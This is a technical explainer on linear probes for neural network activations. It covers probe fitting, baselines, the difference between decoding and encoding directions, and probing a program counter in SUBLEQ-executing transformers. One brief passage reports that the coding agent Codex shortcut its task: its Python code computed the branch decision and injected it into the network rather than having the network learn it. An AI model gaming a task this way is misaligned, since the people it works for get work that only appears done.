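# Linear probes: reading variables out of neural network activations, and what happens when a variable is spread across many dimensions

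## What is a linear probe?

A linear probe is a small statistical model fitted to the internal numbers of a neural network to predict something already known about the input. For example, a network might learn to execute short computer programs. At each step, the program counter, which is the number of the instruction that runs next, has one correct value. The network outputs only a final answer, but it computes thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. If a weighted sum of those numbers predicts the program counter on programs not used to fit the probe, then the program counter is readable inside the network at that point.

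The name comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers and compared these probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. Training a probe adjusts the probe's own weights but sends no training signal back to the network, so the network doesn't change. Language researchers had the same idea slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies perhaps the first examples as two 2015 papers in which researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system.

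### Activations, coordinates and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position for one input. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cut their input into tokens (words, word fragments or symbols) and keep one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe a layer in two steps, here without a rescaling operation that they also leave out:

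h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Attn is the attention step, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The stream at any layer therefore equals the original token embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. This additive account comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Researchers often attach their probes to the residual stream because everything one layer passes to a later one travels through it.

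An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space. A coordinate is one of the entries, the 17th number, say. A direction is a vector u of length 1 in the same space, and the value of the activation along that direction is the dot product

u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d,

a weighted mix of the coordinates. Each coordinate is also a direction (a single 1, and zeros elsewhere), but almost all directions are mixtures. A variable can thus lie along one single direction and still touch every coordinate a little.

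How much a single coordinate means depends on where it is in the network. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates natural units. The residual stream has no such function, so in principle one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and have the same network with different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, start from the finding that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained transformers. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate.

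### Fitting and scoring a probe

The procedure is short.

1. Run the network, with its weights frozen, on a collection of inputs.
2. Store the activation at the chosen layer and position for each input.
3. Label each stored activation with the true value of the variable. For a program, an ordinary interpreter supplies it.
4. Fit the probe on one part of the labelled activations.
5. Score it on the rest.

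Fitting a probe takes several passes over the data, so storing the activations saves a lot of time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but could read 6,000 stored examples a second from disk.

The held-out part in the last step is essential. A probe on d coordinates has d weights and a constant, which is enough to fit any two-way labelling of d + 1 activations in general position, even if the labels come from a coin toss. With activations of 4,096 numbers and only 1,000 examples, perfect accuracy on the training part is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the variable. The problem was extreme for Alain and Bengio because some layers of their image networks output hundreds of thousands of numbers or more. In one network they kept a random 1,000 per layer, and in another they pooled each channel over the image.

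What form the probe takes depends on the variable. For a variable with two values, such as a flag that is on or off, the usual choice is logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The vector w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct value. The probe's guess changes from one value to the other where w·h + b = 0, a flat boundary through activation space.

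A program counter has more than two values. Multinomial regression gives each value k its own weight vector and constant:

p(y = k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Alain and Bengio used this form. Training either it or the two-valued version is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A low score must therefore have some other cause.

For a numerical variable, such as an integer in memory, the standard tool is ridge regression. The prediction is ŷ = w·h + b, and the fit minimises

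(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the N training examples. The penalty λ keeps the weights small, which helps when coordinates are numerous or strongly correlated. There is an exact solution:

w = (C + λI)⁻¹ a

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and a is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the variable.

The usual score for the classifiers is accuracy, the share of held-out examples on which the probe guesses right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the best accuracy possible without looking at the activation. With K equally frequent values, chance is 1/K. With unequal frequencies, it is the share of the most common value, so if a flag is off in 90% of steps, a probe can reach 90% accuracy by always guessing "off". Belinkov also lists stricter comparisons, including the same probe on a randomised version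 of the network.

Regression probes usually come with R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect probe scores 1. Always guessing the mean ȳ scores 0, which is the chance level here. A bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

### Why the probe is linear

A very powerful probe can succeed by computing a variable itself, which reveals nothing about the layer under study. Later layers of a network never contain more information about the input than the input itself does. This follows from the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. The text of a program, for example, already determines its program counter at every step, so a sufficiently powerful probe could read the text, execute the program and report the right answer.

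The form of the information changes from layer to layer, and a linear probe succeeds only where a weighted sum is enough to read it. On ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio found that a probe for the image's category was wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last, and the error rarely rose from one block to the next. Some of this improvement may come from the probe having more numbers to work with, because after pooling it had 256 at the first block and 2,048 at the last. But across the six blocks that all supplied 1,024, the error still fell from 77% to 51%.

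Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue against the preference for simple probes, on the grounds that the best estimate of how much information a representation holds requires the most complex probe. That is correct for the amount of information, but researchers who use linear probes mostly want to know how accessible it is. A low score from a linear probe does not show that the variable is absent, since it may be present in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum.

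The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that a neural network, despite being deep and nonlinear, holds its variables in a form that a linear probe can read. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which networks encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, in which they encode all or the vast majority of features this way.

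One argument for it comes from the architecture. Attention heads and MLP blocks both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, and the final output step of a language model is also a matrix multiplication. A row of such a matrix can pick up a variable in one step if the variable already lies along a direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem, which states that any feature the network decodes through a linear map must occupy a subspace that stays the same across contexts. Much of the conclusion is already in the premise, since the theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover.

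In a more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear output step with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The probe did far better than guessing, which would give about 1%, but far worse than the network itself. In some training runs, the network arranged its numbers in a circle, as seen in earlier work on modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded too. So training without a linear output step can produce linearly readable variables, but it doesn't always.

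Barez and colleagues take the success of linear probes across many models and concepts as support for the weak version of the hypothesis. Their evidence against the strong version is that some features are spread over several interacting subspaces and some algorithms depend on nonlinear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Decoding and encoding directions

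It is a mistake to use a probe's weights to find where a variable is in the network, even when the probe works. A network with only two coordinates shows why.

Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be random noise, independent of y, with mean 0 and variance σ². The activation is

h = (y + n, n).

A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts w₁(y + n) + w₂n. Its average squared error is

(1 − w₁)² + σ²(w₁ + w₂)²

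and this reaches zero at w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the noise cancels, and y comes out exactly.

With Gaussian noise and σ = 2, the sign of the first coordinate alone matches y about 69% of the time. The second coordinate is pure noise, so alone it gives 50%, which is chance. Yet the probe puts equally large weights on both, and adding the second coordinate raises accuracy from 69% to 100% because it measures the noise in the first.

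The decoding direction is the weight vector the probe uses to read the variable, here (1, −1). The encoding direction is the direction in which the average activation moves when the variable changes. When y goes from −1 to +1, the average activation moves from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the encoding direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the decoding direction.

The distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, open with the same arithmetic, in which one channel records a brain signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records the disturbance alone. They were writing for colleagues who took large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task, and they gave the example of a surgeon who decides where to cut on that basis. Their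 second example makes the mismatch worse. Two classes differ in their average on channel 1 and have the same average on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone correlates with the class at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92, and it gives channel 2, which has no class information on its own, twice the weight of channel 1.

Their remedy is a formula. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the encoding direction, up to scale:

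a ∝ C w

In the two-coordinate example, C has rows (1 + σ², σ²) and (σ², σ²), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), as expected. The two directions coincide when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues thought real brain recordings rarely meet this condition.

Ridge regression works in the opposite direction to this formula, computing the decoding direction w from the encoding direction a as w = (C + λI)⁻¹a. As the penalty λ grows, the matrix C has less effect and w turns towards a. In the example with σ = 2, the ratio of the second weight to the first is −1 without a penalty, −0.8 at λ = 1 and −0.5 at λ = 4. The decoding direction therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose, which is another reason not to treat it as a description of the network.

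Research on artificial networks has since adopted this distinction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) repeats the exercise on simulated activations whose true concept direction is (1, 0), and finds that a classifier's weights turn away from that direction as the disturbance changes, while the encoding estimate stays the same. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) concludes that projecting out the encoding direction removes everything a linear probe could read about a variable, while projecting out the decoding direction generally does not. In the small example, deleting the encoding direction (1, 0) leaves only n, while deleting the decoding direction (1, −1) leaves y/2 + n in both coordinates, from which a new probe still guesses y correctly about 60% of the time.

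### What a probe score leaves open

If a probe reads the program counter with 98% accuracy on held-out programs, that does not by itself show that training put the information there in readable form. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% on the input to 2% at a deeper layer, because random layers happen to be useful transformations. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), an audit of what language models represent about geometric drawings, therefore compares its probes with others trained on shuffled labels, on activations from a randomly initialised network, and on the raw input. Control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels, serve a similar purpose.

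The score also doesn't show how the network spreads the variable across the activation's coordinates. A probe can reach 98% accuracy using one coordinate or a thousand. Its weights aren't enough to tell which, because a large weight may be on a coordinate that only cancels noise. Finding out requires ablation, which means removing parts of the activation and measuring what is lost.

A probe can read a variable that the network doesn't use. Belinkov attributes this problem to training the network and the probe in two separate steps, the second of which doesn't involve the network's original task. For example, the program counter might be left over from an earlier computation, and a probe could read it even if no later layer used it. To find out whether the network uses a variable, a researcher has to change the activation while the network runs and see whether the output changes too.

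## How can a probe read a program counter or a memory value?

To probe a network that executes programs, a researcher takes the labels from the machine state, which consists of the program counter and the contents of memory. Together, these determine what the program does next. A program's trace is the sequence of states it passes through, and *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics* (2023) treats the collection of all its traces as the program's meaning.

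### A computer with one instruction

SUBLEQ is about the simplest computer there is. It has a single instruction, "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero", which comes with three addresses a, b and c. Writing mem[x] for the number at address x, one step is:

mem[b] ← mem[b] − mem[a]

if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to c; otherwise go to the next instruction

With unlimited memory, programs built only from this instruction can compute anything that any computer can. *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq* (2011) describes the ordinary version, in which memory is one array of integers that holds both the program and its data. The first instruction starts at address 0, and a jump to a negative address halts the program. Each instruction fills three neighbouring cells, so the next one is at the program counter plus 3.

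Suppose the counter is 0 and cells 0, 1 and 2 hold 24, 25 and 9. Then a = 24, b = 25 and c = 9. Cell 24 holds 5 and cell 25 holds 3. The machine computes 3 − 5 = −2 and writes −2 into cell 25. Because −2 is at most 0, the counter jumps to 9.

Cells 9, 10 and 11 hold 26, 27 and 0, and cells 26 and 27 hold 2 and 7. The machine computes 7 − 2 = 5 and writes 5 into cell 27. Because 5 is more than 0, the machine doesn't jump, and the counter moves to 12.

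Each step changed only the counter and one memory cell. No SUBLEQ step changes more than that, which matters later for scoring.

### Networks whose layout is known

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) showed how to run SUBLEQ in a transformer by choosing every weight by hand instead of training it. The network takes the whole machine state as input and outputs the state after one instruction, and a loop outside the network feeds the output back in. Each pass uses nine layers, however long the program is.

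The input is a table of numbers with n columns, one for each token. Some columns are a scratchpad for intermediate results, some are memory cells, and each of the others holds one instruction. A jump-free step therefore adds 1 to the counter instead of 3, and a program can't overwrite its own instructions. (That second restriction isn't essential. The SUBLEQ interpreter in *ALTA* (2024), a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, keeps program and data in one memory and needs only three layers per instruction.)

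Giannou and colleagues store every integer bit by bit, with +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. The program counter, which is the binary address of the current instruction, occupies log₂ n coordinates of the first column. To fetch the instruction, an attention head takes the dot product of the counter with the address of every column. Each matching bit adds 1 and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the product reaches its maximum only at the column whose address matches the counter. Two more heads then fetch mem[a] and mem[b], and later layers subtract and write the result back to cell b.

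The branch decision is a single number, the flag, which has to be 1 when the result is negative or zero. With ReLU(x) for the larger of x and 0, and r₁ to r_N for the bits of the result, it is

flag = ReLU(r_N) + ReLU(1 − N − Σᵢ rᵢ)

The top bit r_N is +1 exactly when the result is negative, which takes care of the first term. The second term equals 1 only if all N bits are −1, meaning the result is zero. (The paper prints + N in the second term, which would make the flag positive for every result.) Finally, the next counter is

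p_next = 2 ReLU(p₊ − flag) + 2 ReLU(p_c − (1 − flag)) − 1

in each coordinate, where p₊ is the address of the following instruction and p_c is the jump target. A flag of 1 wipes out the first term and leaves p_c, and a flag of 0 leaves p₊.

Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, extended this design to 22 instructions in eight layers. The standard version has 155 rows and 1,024 columns, and Turkcan's project page numbers the rows. Rows 30 to 37 hold an 8-bit memory value, and rows 84 to 93 hold the ten bits of the program counter. A correct readout of the counter from the scratchpad column is therefore

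counter = 511.5 + 256h₈₄ + 128h₈₅ + … + h₉₂ + 0.5h₉₃

and a correct readout of a memory cell from that cell's column is

value = −0.5 − 64h₃₀ + 32h₃₁ + … + h₃₆ + 0.5h₃₇

The program counter and a memory value are each a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, which a linear probe can learn. In one hardware test, the network raised a memory cell from 5 to 6 and moved the counter from 192 to 193. Of the counter rows, only row 93 changed, from −1 to +1. The weight on that row is 1/512 of the weight on row 84, but a probe needs it to tell 192 from 193, so the size of a weight can be a misleading guide to its importance.

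A probe also has to read the right column at the right layer. Every memory cell uses the same rows, so only the column distinguishes cell 7 from cell 8. The layer matters because Loom fetches the instruction in layer 1, subtracts in layer 4, works out the branch flag in layer 6 and selects the next program counter in layer 7.

This makes Loom useful for checking a probing method before using it on a network nobody understands. If a linear probe on the scratchpad column reads the next counter without error after layer 3, it must be relying on some regularity in the test programs, because the network doesn't select between jumping and continuing until a later layer.

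One such regularity is easy to create by accident. If all the activations come from a single program that never rewrites itself, each counter value always appears with the same three addresses a, b and c, which Loom copies into the scratchpad column. A probe could then identify the counter from the copied addresses without using rows 84 to 93. Using activations from many different programs removes this shortcut.

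Other hand-built networks also store variables in separate blocks. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) gives the next program counter its own field in a residual stream whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) puts the counter in a dedicated subspace. This separation makes it easier to prove that a construction works, but it isn't evidence that training would produce the same layout. Giannou and colleagues warn that their design process has nothing in common with how real language models are trained.

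### A SUBLEQ computer found by training

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-developed the 2023 construction, wanted to know whether gradient descent could find such a computer by itself. He says in *Can You Train a Computer?* (published as dimitrisp) that one of his students tried and failed, and that he later gave the problem to two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

Codex never produced a network that did all the computation itself. Its Python code worked out the branch decision and injected the answer into the forward pass, and it fetched mem[a] and mem[b] before the transformer ran. A probe on that network might well read the branch decision perfectly, but it would only be reading what the Python code had put there. It's worth checking whether outside code supplies any of the variables before fitting probes.

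Claude Code, with more guidance, trained a standard transformer with 6 layers, 8 attention heads, width 256 and 4.9 million parameters. The machine has 32 memory cells with values from −128 to 127. The input is 33 tokens, one for each cell and one for the program counter. An address needs five bits, so three addresses don't fit into one 8-bit cell, and an instruction has to take up three cells, as in the worked example.

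The network was trained on single steps from mostly random programs. In a blog post, Papailiopoulos reports that it executed all of the roughly 3,700 held-out steps correctly. He also tested it on about 800 instances of programs that never appeared whole in the training data, such as multiplication and Fibonacci numbers, and it got more than 99.5% of them right. The longest correct run was 61 steps, computing the square root of 100. These figures are all his own, but he has released the code and trained weights.

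Overall accuracy is misleading for this task. A step changes at most 2 of the 33 tokens, so a network that copies its input gets at least 31 of 33 right, or about 94%, without executing anything. To keep the network from learning only to copy, the agent weighted the changed tokens 100 times as heavily as the others. If the error were the same on every token, this would raise the changed tokens' share of the training loss from 6% to 87%. The trained network made few mistakes, and almost all of them were failures to copy one of the roughly 30 values that should have stayed the same.

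This training doesn't force the network to keep a program counter in any particular place, though it is possible to train for that. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) describes a network trained with extra loss terms on its internal steps. Without the term for choosing operations, the network could still reduce its errors on the registers while its named operation signals drifted away from the true ones. So a network can produce correct outputs even when its internal signals no longer match their labels. Papailiopoulos's network has no labeled signals, and his post reports no probes.

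### Choosing what to predict

A literature search up to October 2026 found no published experiment that decodes a program counter from hidden activations and then uses top-k ablation to measure how concentrated it is. The closest is *Refit the Probe* (2026), which removes the top k directions from networks that track parity (whether a count is odd or even) or the depth of nested brackets. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) also studies a network that tracks a count, but it ablates only the final hidden states and doesn't run the transformer again afterwards. The experiment has been designed for a SUBLEQ network but not yet run, and most of the difficulty is in choosing a target that could be informative.

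The current program counter is a bad target for a probe because it is already in the input. Each of its values has its own embedding, so a probe on the counter's token can read it before the first layer runs. Memory values have the same problem. A memory cell has 256 possible values and its embedding has 256 coordinates, which is usually enough for a linear probe to fit even random labels. A linear probe on the cell's own token can therefore learn almost any yes-or-no property of the value, including whether it is prime, without any computation by the network.

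The other end of the network has a similar problem. The final output step multiplies each token's last activation by a matrix to get a score for every possible value, so that matrix is already a linear probe. If the network is accurate, the next counter must be readable at the counter's token after the last layer, and the new value of cell b at cell b's token.

The interesting results are in between, for variables that combine several tokens. Three good candidates are the difference mem[b] − mem[a], the branch decision and the next counter. To compute any of them, the network has to use the counter to find the instruction and then the instruction to find the operands.

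Even probes for the branch decision and the difference mem[b] − mem[a] need baselines stricter than chance. Suppose mem[a] and mem[b] are independent and spread evenly from −50 to 50. The jump then happens in about half of all steps, but a probe on cell b's token that has access only to the old value of mem[b] can predict the branch decision about 75% of the time by guessing "jump" whenever that value is at most 0. For the difference, mem[b] alone gives an R-squared of 0.5.

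A chance baseline of 1/32 is far too low for the next counter, because a probe that always adds 3 to the current counter is right on every step that doesn't jump. The only other possible value is c, which is also in the input.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The experimenters probed four language models for the final value of a variable in real Python code. Probes on three of the four models scored 2.8 to 3.7 times chance when chance meant guessing from the whole vocabulary. But guessing among the values already in the prompt succeeds about 31% of the time, and the probes on all four models scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times that rate, so none was clearly better than guessing.

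One remedy is to test the probe on pairs of states that differ in one number. In the second worked step, the machine computed 7 − 2 = 5 and continued at 12. If cell 26 holds 7 instead of 2, the result is 0 and the machine jumps to cell 0. The counter, the instruction and mem[b] are the same in both states, so a probe that gets both right can't be relying on those three alone.

### A linear probe can subtract

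A probe for the difference can also mislead by doing the subtraction itself. The difference is a weighted sum, with weight 1 on mem[b] and −1 on mem[a], so a regression probe can compute it if attention has copied both operands into one activation in a form from which a probe can read each as a number. The same probe then gives the branch decision, which depends only on whether the difference is below 0.5. In Loom, a probe could therefore read both the difference and the branch decision in the scratchpad column after layer 3, before the network has subtracted anything.

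The lowest bit of the difference gives a better test. It shows whether the difference is odd, which happens when exactly one of the two operands is odd. Take an even and an odd value for each operand. That makes four combinations, and the probe should score "odd" for two of them and "even" for the other two. If the activation is just the sum of a part that depends on mem[a] and a part that depends on mem[b], the probe's score has the same form:

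s(even, even) + s(odd, odd) = s(even, odd) + s(odd, even)

The two scores on the left would both have to be below the threshold and the two on the right above it, which is impossible, so at least one of the four must be wrong. If the operands are independent and odd and even values are equally common, no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy on such an activation. Clearly higher accuracy at some layer would be good evidence that the network has combined the operands by then, not just put them side by side.

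A low score would be harder to interpret, because the network might store the difference as a length along one direction. "Odd" and "even" would then alternate along that direction, so no linear probe could separate them.

### One number, eight bits or 256 classes

The format of the labels matters as well as the choice of variable. An 8-bit value can be labeled as one number for a regression, as eight yes-or-no labels, or as one of 256 classes. What each probe can recover depends on how the network stores the value.

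| How the network stores the value | Regression on the number | One probe per bit | One class per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length along one direction | Works | Only the sign bit | Works if there is little noise |
| One direction per bit | Works | Works | Works |
| One direction per value | Works | Works | Works |

A probe with 256 classes can work even when the value v is only a length along one direction, because it can give class k the score 2kv − k², which is linear in v and highest for the k closest to v. Classes also suit values that the network arranges along a curve, where a straight-line regression may fail. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a language model that represents position this way.

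Probes with more parameters need more training data. On activations of 256 numbers, a regression has 257 parameters, eight probes that each read one bit have 2,056 in total, and a probe with 256 classes has 65,792. With 5,000 examples, the last probe would have only about 20 per class.

R-squared and bit accuracy aren't directly comparable either. For values spread evenly from −128 to 127, an R-squared of 0.99 leaves a typical error of about 7, so rounding the prediction would give the exact value only about 5% of the time. Bit probes that are each 95% accurate, with independent errors, get all eight bits right in 66% of cases. A nearly correct program counter or memory address is no use, so the share of exactly correct values is the fairest common measure.

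The counter itself is easier. If a program has up to eight instructions laid end to end from cell 0, the counter usually takes only the eight values 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 21. The probe can then use one class per value, and chance accuracy is 1/8 or higher. Program length should stay fixed, because the high values never occur in shorter programs and a probe could gain accuracy just by detecting the length.

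### Choosing the token and the layer

Papailiopoulos's network has 33 tokens, and each can be read at seven depths (before the first layer and after each of the six layers), which gives 231 activations per step. The branch decision could be in any of them, since every token can draw on every other one. The counter's token and cell b's token are the obvious places to start, because the network has to output its two results there.

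Because b changes from one instruction to the next, a researcher can fit either a separate probe for each of the 32 cells or one shared probe that always takes the activation at the current cell b. Published work uses both approaches. *Refit the Probe* uses a single probe per layer for all positions, so that the ablation removes the same direction the probe finds. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that carries out intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of written text. Every combination of token, depth and target has its own 50-class probe, which came to 896 probes for one sequence length. These probes showed that one of the task's variables was largely unreadable at the hidden reasoning tokens but easy to read at two tokens near the answer, a difference that averaging over positions would have hidden.

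Testing probes in many places raises the risk that one will score well by chance. If 231 useless probes for the branch decision are each tested on 1,000 balanced examples, and their errors are independent, the best will typically score about 54%. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes a sensible plan to limit this risk, which is to fix 20 combinations of layer and token in advance, test them on one development model, and try to replicate the results on two more models only if the probes meet preset criteria. A SUBLEQ experiment could do the same with several networks trained from different random starting weights.

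### Splitting the data and scoring the result

The test examples must come from different programs than the training examples. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), which probes language models on Python programs, puts all the activations from one program in the same set, either training or test. This matters even more in SUBLEQ, because two successive states of a run agree in at least 31 of their 33 tokens. If individual steps were split at random, nearly every test example would have a near-duplicate in the training set.

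Copying is also a problem when the target is the next state of memory. A step changes at most one of the 32 cells, so a probe that reads each cell's old value from that cell's token gets at least 31 of 32 right, or 97%, before the first layer. The average over all cells would hide whether the probe can read the one new value. The cell that the instruction writes to therefore needs a separate score, which should leave out steps where mem[a] is 0, because subtracting 0 changes nothing and copying gives the right answer. The next counter likewise needs separate scores for steps that jump and steps that don't.

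If the trained network works in the same order as the hand-built ones, probe accuracy on the lowest bit of the difference should rise above 75% at some layer, and the next counter should become readable on jumping steps at that layer or later. But the trained network has six layers where Giannou and colleagues used nine, and it doesn't have to keep the stages separate. It could compare mem[a] with mem[b] directly and decide the branch at the counter's token while it is still computing the difference at other tokens. The next counter would then be readable before the difference is.

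## What program state have probes found, and what have they missed?

Most published evidence on program state concerns variables other than the program counter. Researchers have probed for a robot's position, the number of open brackets, the values of variables and the status of a login session.

### A robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The programs are written in a reduced version of the teaching language Karel, with five commands (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker) and no loops or branches. Each training text shows five grids before a program runs, the same grids afterwards, and then the program, which has six to ten commands. After training on 500,000 such texts, the 350-million-parameter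 model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

The training texts never show a grid halfway through a program. Jin and Rinard probed for these intermediate states while the model was writing, testing for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They averaged the activations over all layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers and scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies (the cube root of their product). A linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score rose closely in line with the share of correct programs (R-squared 0.904).

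The probes could also get these scores if the activations only recorded the starting grids and the commands so far, because a good enough probe could learn to execute the commands itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the commands. One version swapped left and right turns, and the other gave all five commands new meanings, so that "move", for example, turned the robot left. They reran every program under the new rules to get new labels, then trained new probes on the original activations. If the activations were only a record, probes should learn the new rules as easily as the original ones.

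| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations represent the robot's real state. The drop is largest when all commands change, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the changed rules leave more to keep track of, regardless of what the model represents. Under the original rules, two of the five commands turn the robot and two only affect markers. Under the changed rules, four turn it and the fifth moves it. Swapping only left and right is a better control because it keeps the number of turns and moves the same. With that swap, the linear probe loses 5.9 points and the others lose about 2.

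Jin and Rinard expect this gap to be small, since a probe that can read the robot's true path can often compute its mirror image. But some of the gap may come from the prompt rather than from the model's own tracking. The prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules, and these can help a probe for the original states more directly than a probe for the swapped ones.

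In a further test, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model existing programs. For the state after the latest command the model had read, the linear probe's advantage over the swapped rules fell from 4.5 points to 0.7, and the other probes had an advantage of 0.3 points or less. Such prompts did not appear in training, which may have made the model worse at tracking the state. Still, the evidence that the model executes the commands itself is weaker than it appears from the scores of about 80%.

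Memorization of the training texts is a less likely explanation. Those texts included results only for programs with at least six commands, yet the linear probe read the robot's position correctly 85.0% of the time after one command and 60.1% after five.

Results also differ greatly between the three targets, which the combined score doesn't show. After one command, the linear probe was right about direction only 46.7% of the time, while the probe with two hidden layers reached 89.1%. The robot's direction is its starting direction plus the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, modulo 4. If an activation holds the starting direction and the turns separately, a linear probe can't combine them, for the same reason that it can't tell from two separate operands whether their difference is odd. A nonlinear probe can do that arithmetic itself. Averaging over layers could also have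 lowered the linear score by mixing layers that contain the result with layers that don't. Training a separate probe on each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

Jin and Rinard also probed for states that the program hadn't reached yet. Two commands ahead, the linear probe scored 60.1% and the probe with two hidden layers scored 77.3%. Guessing that the true current state won't change scores 75.6%, so only the larger probe beat that baseline, by 1.7 points.

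### Counting brackets

A simpler piece of program state is a counter. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained small transformers on strings of brackets. In the language Dyck-1, which has one type of bracket, a closing bracket is allowed only if an earlier bracket is still open. Anyone can check a string by keeping a count that goes up by 1 at each "(" and down by 1 at each ")". The languages Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6 interleave two, four or six types of bracket, each with its own count, so "([)]" is valid.

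Each network had one layer, four attention heads and embeddings of 32 numbers, and learned to predict which symbols could come next. Tiwari and colleagues trained probes on 8,000 strings to read each count after every symbol, and validated them on 2,000. Even the linear probes were highly accurate, while probes trained on randomised counts stayed near chance.

They also tried their probes on a transformer whose weights came from a compiler, Tracr, rather than from training. The compiled program counts brackets, so they knew the right answer in advance, and the probes found it. Loom allows the same kind of check, which makes later failures easier to interpret.

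The probes read the exact value of each count, even though the output of these networks depends only on whether each count is above zero. This is a sign that the networks are really counting.

Accuracy was higher in the languages with more bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to each count changing less often. But chance accuracy probably rises too, because when six types share a string of at most 50 symbols, each count stays close to zero and guessing the most common value is right more often. Position can also help a probe, because in Dyck-1 the count is even after an even number of symbols and odd after an odd number. A probe given only the position would show how much of the accuracy comes from position. Tiwari and colleagues don't claim that the networks use the counts.

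### Python variables

One experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* had six language models track a variable's value through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe on its activations recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidate values in the context would. On those trials, the probe also separated the variable's true value from the most recent value by a factor of 5.5.

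A language model's output is a list of scores, one for every token, and its answer is the token with the highest score. In 29% to 41% of cases, the value that the probe recovered was the model's second choice. The probe did no better than the output scores on any of the six models, so its results don't show that the models had the right value and lost it on the way to the output.

A small example from the same paper shows how a probe can be more accurate than a model's answer even when the model's scores contain all the information in the activation. Let the correct value Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the activation be Z itself. The model gives the answer "0" a score of 0 and the answer "1" a score of Z − 2. The first score is always higher, so the model always answers "0" and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the activation is right every time, but so is a probe on the second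 score, which is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1.

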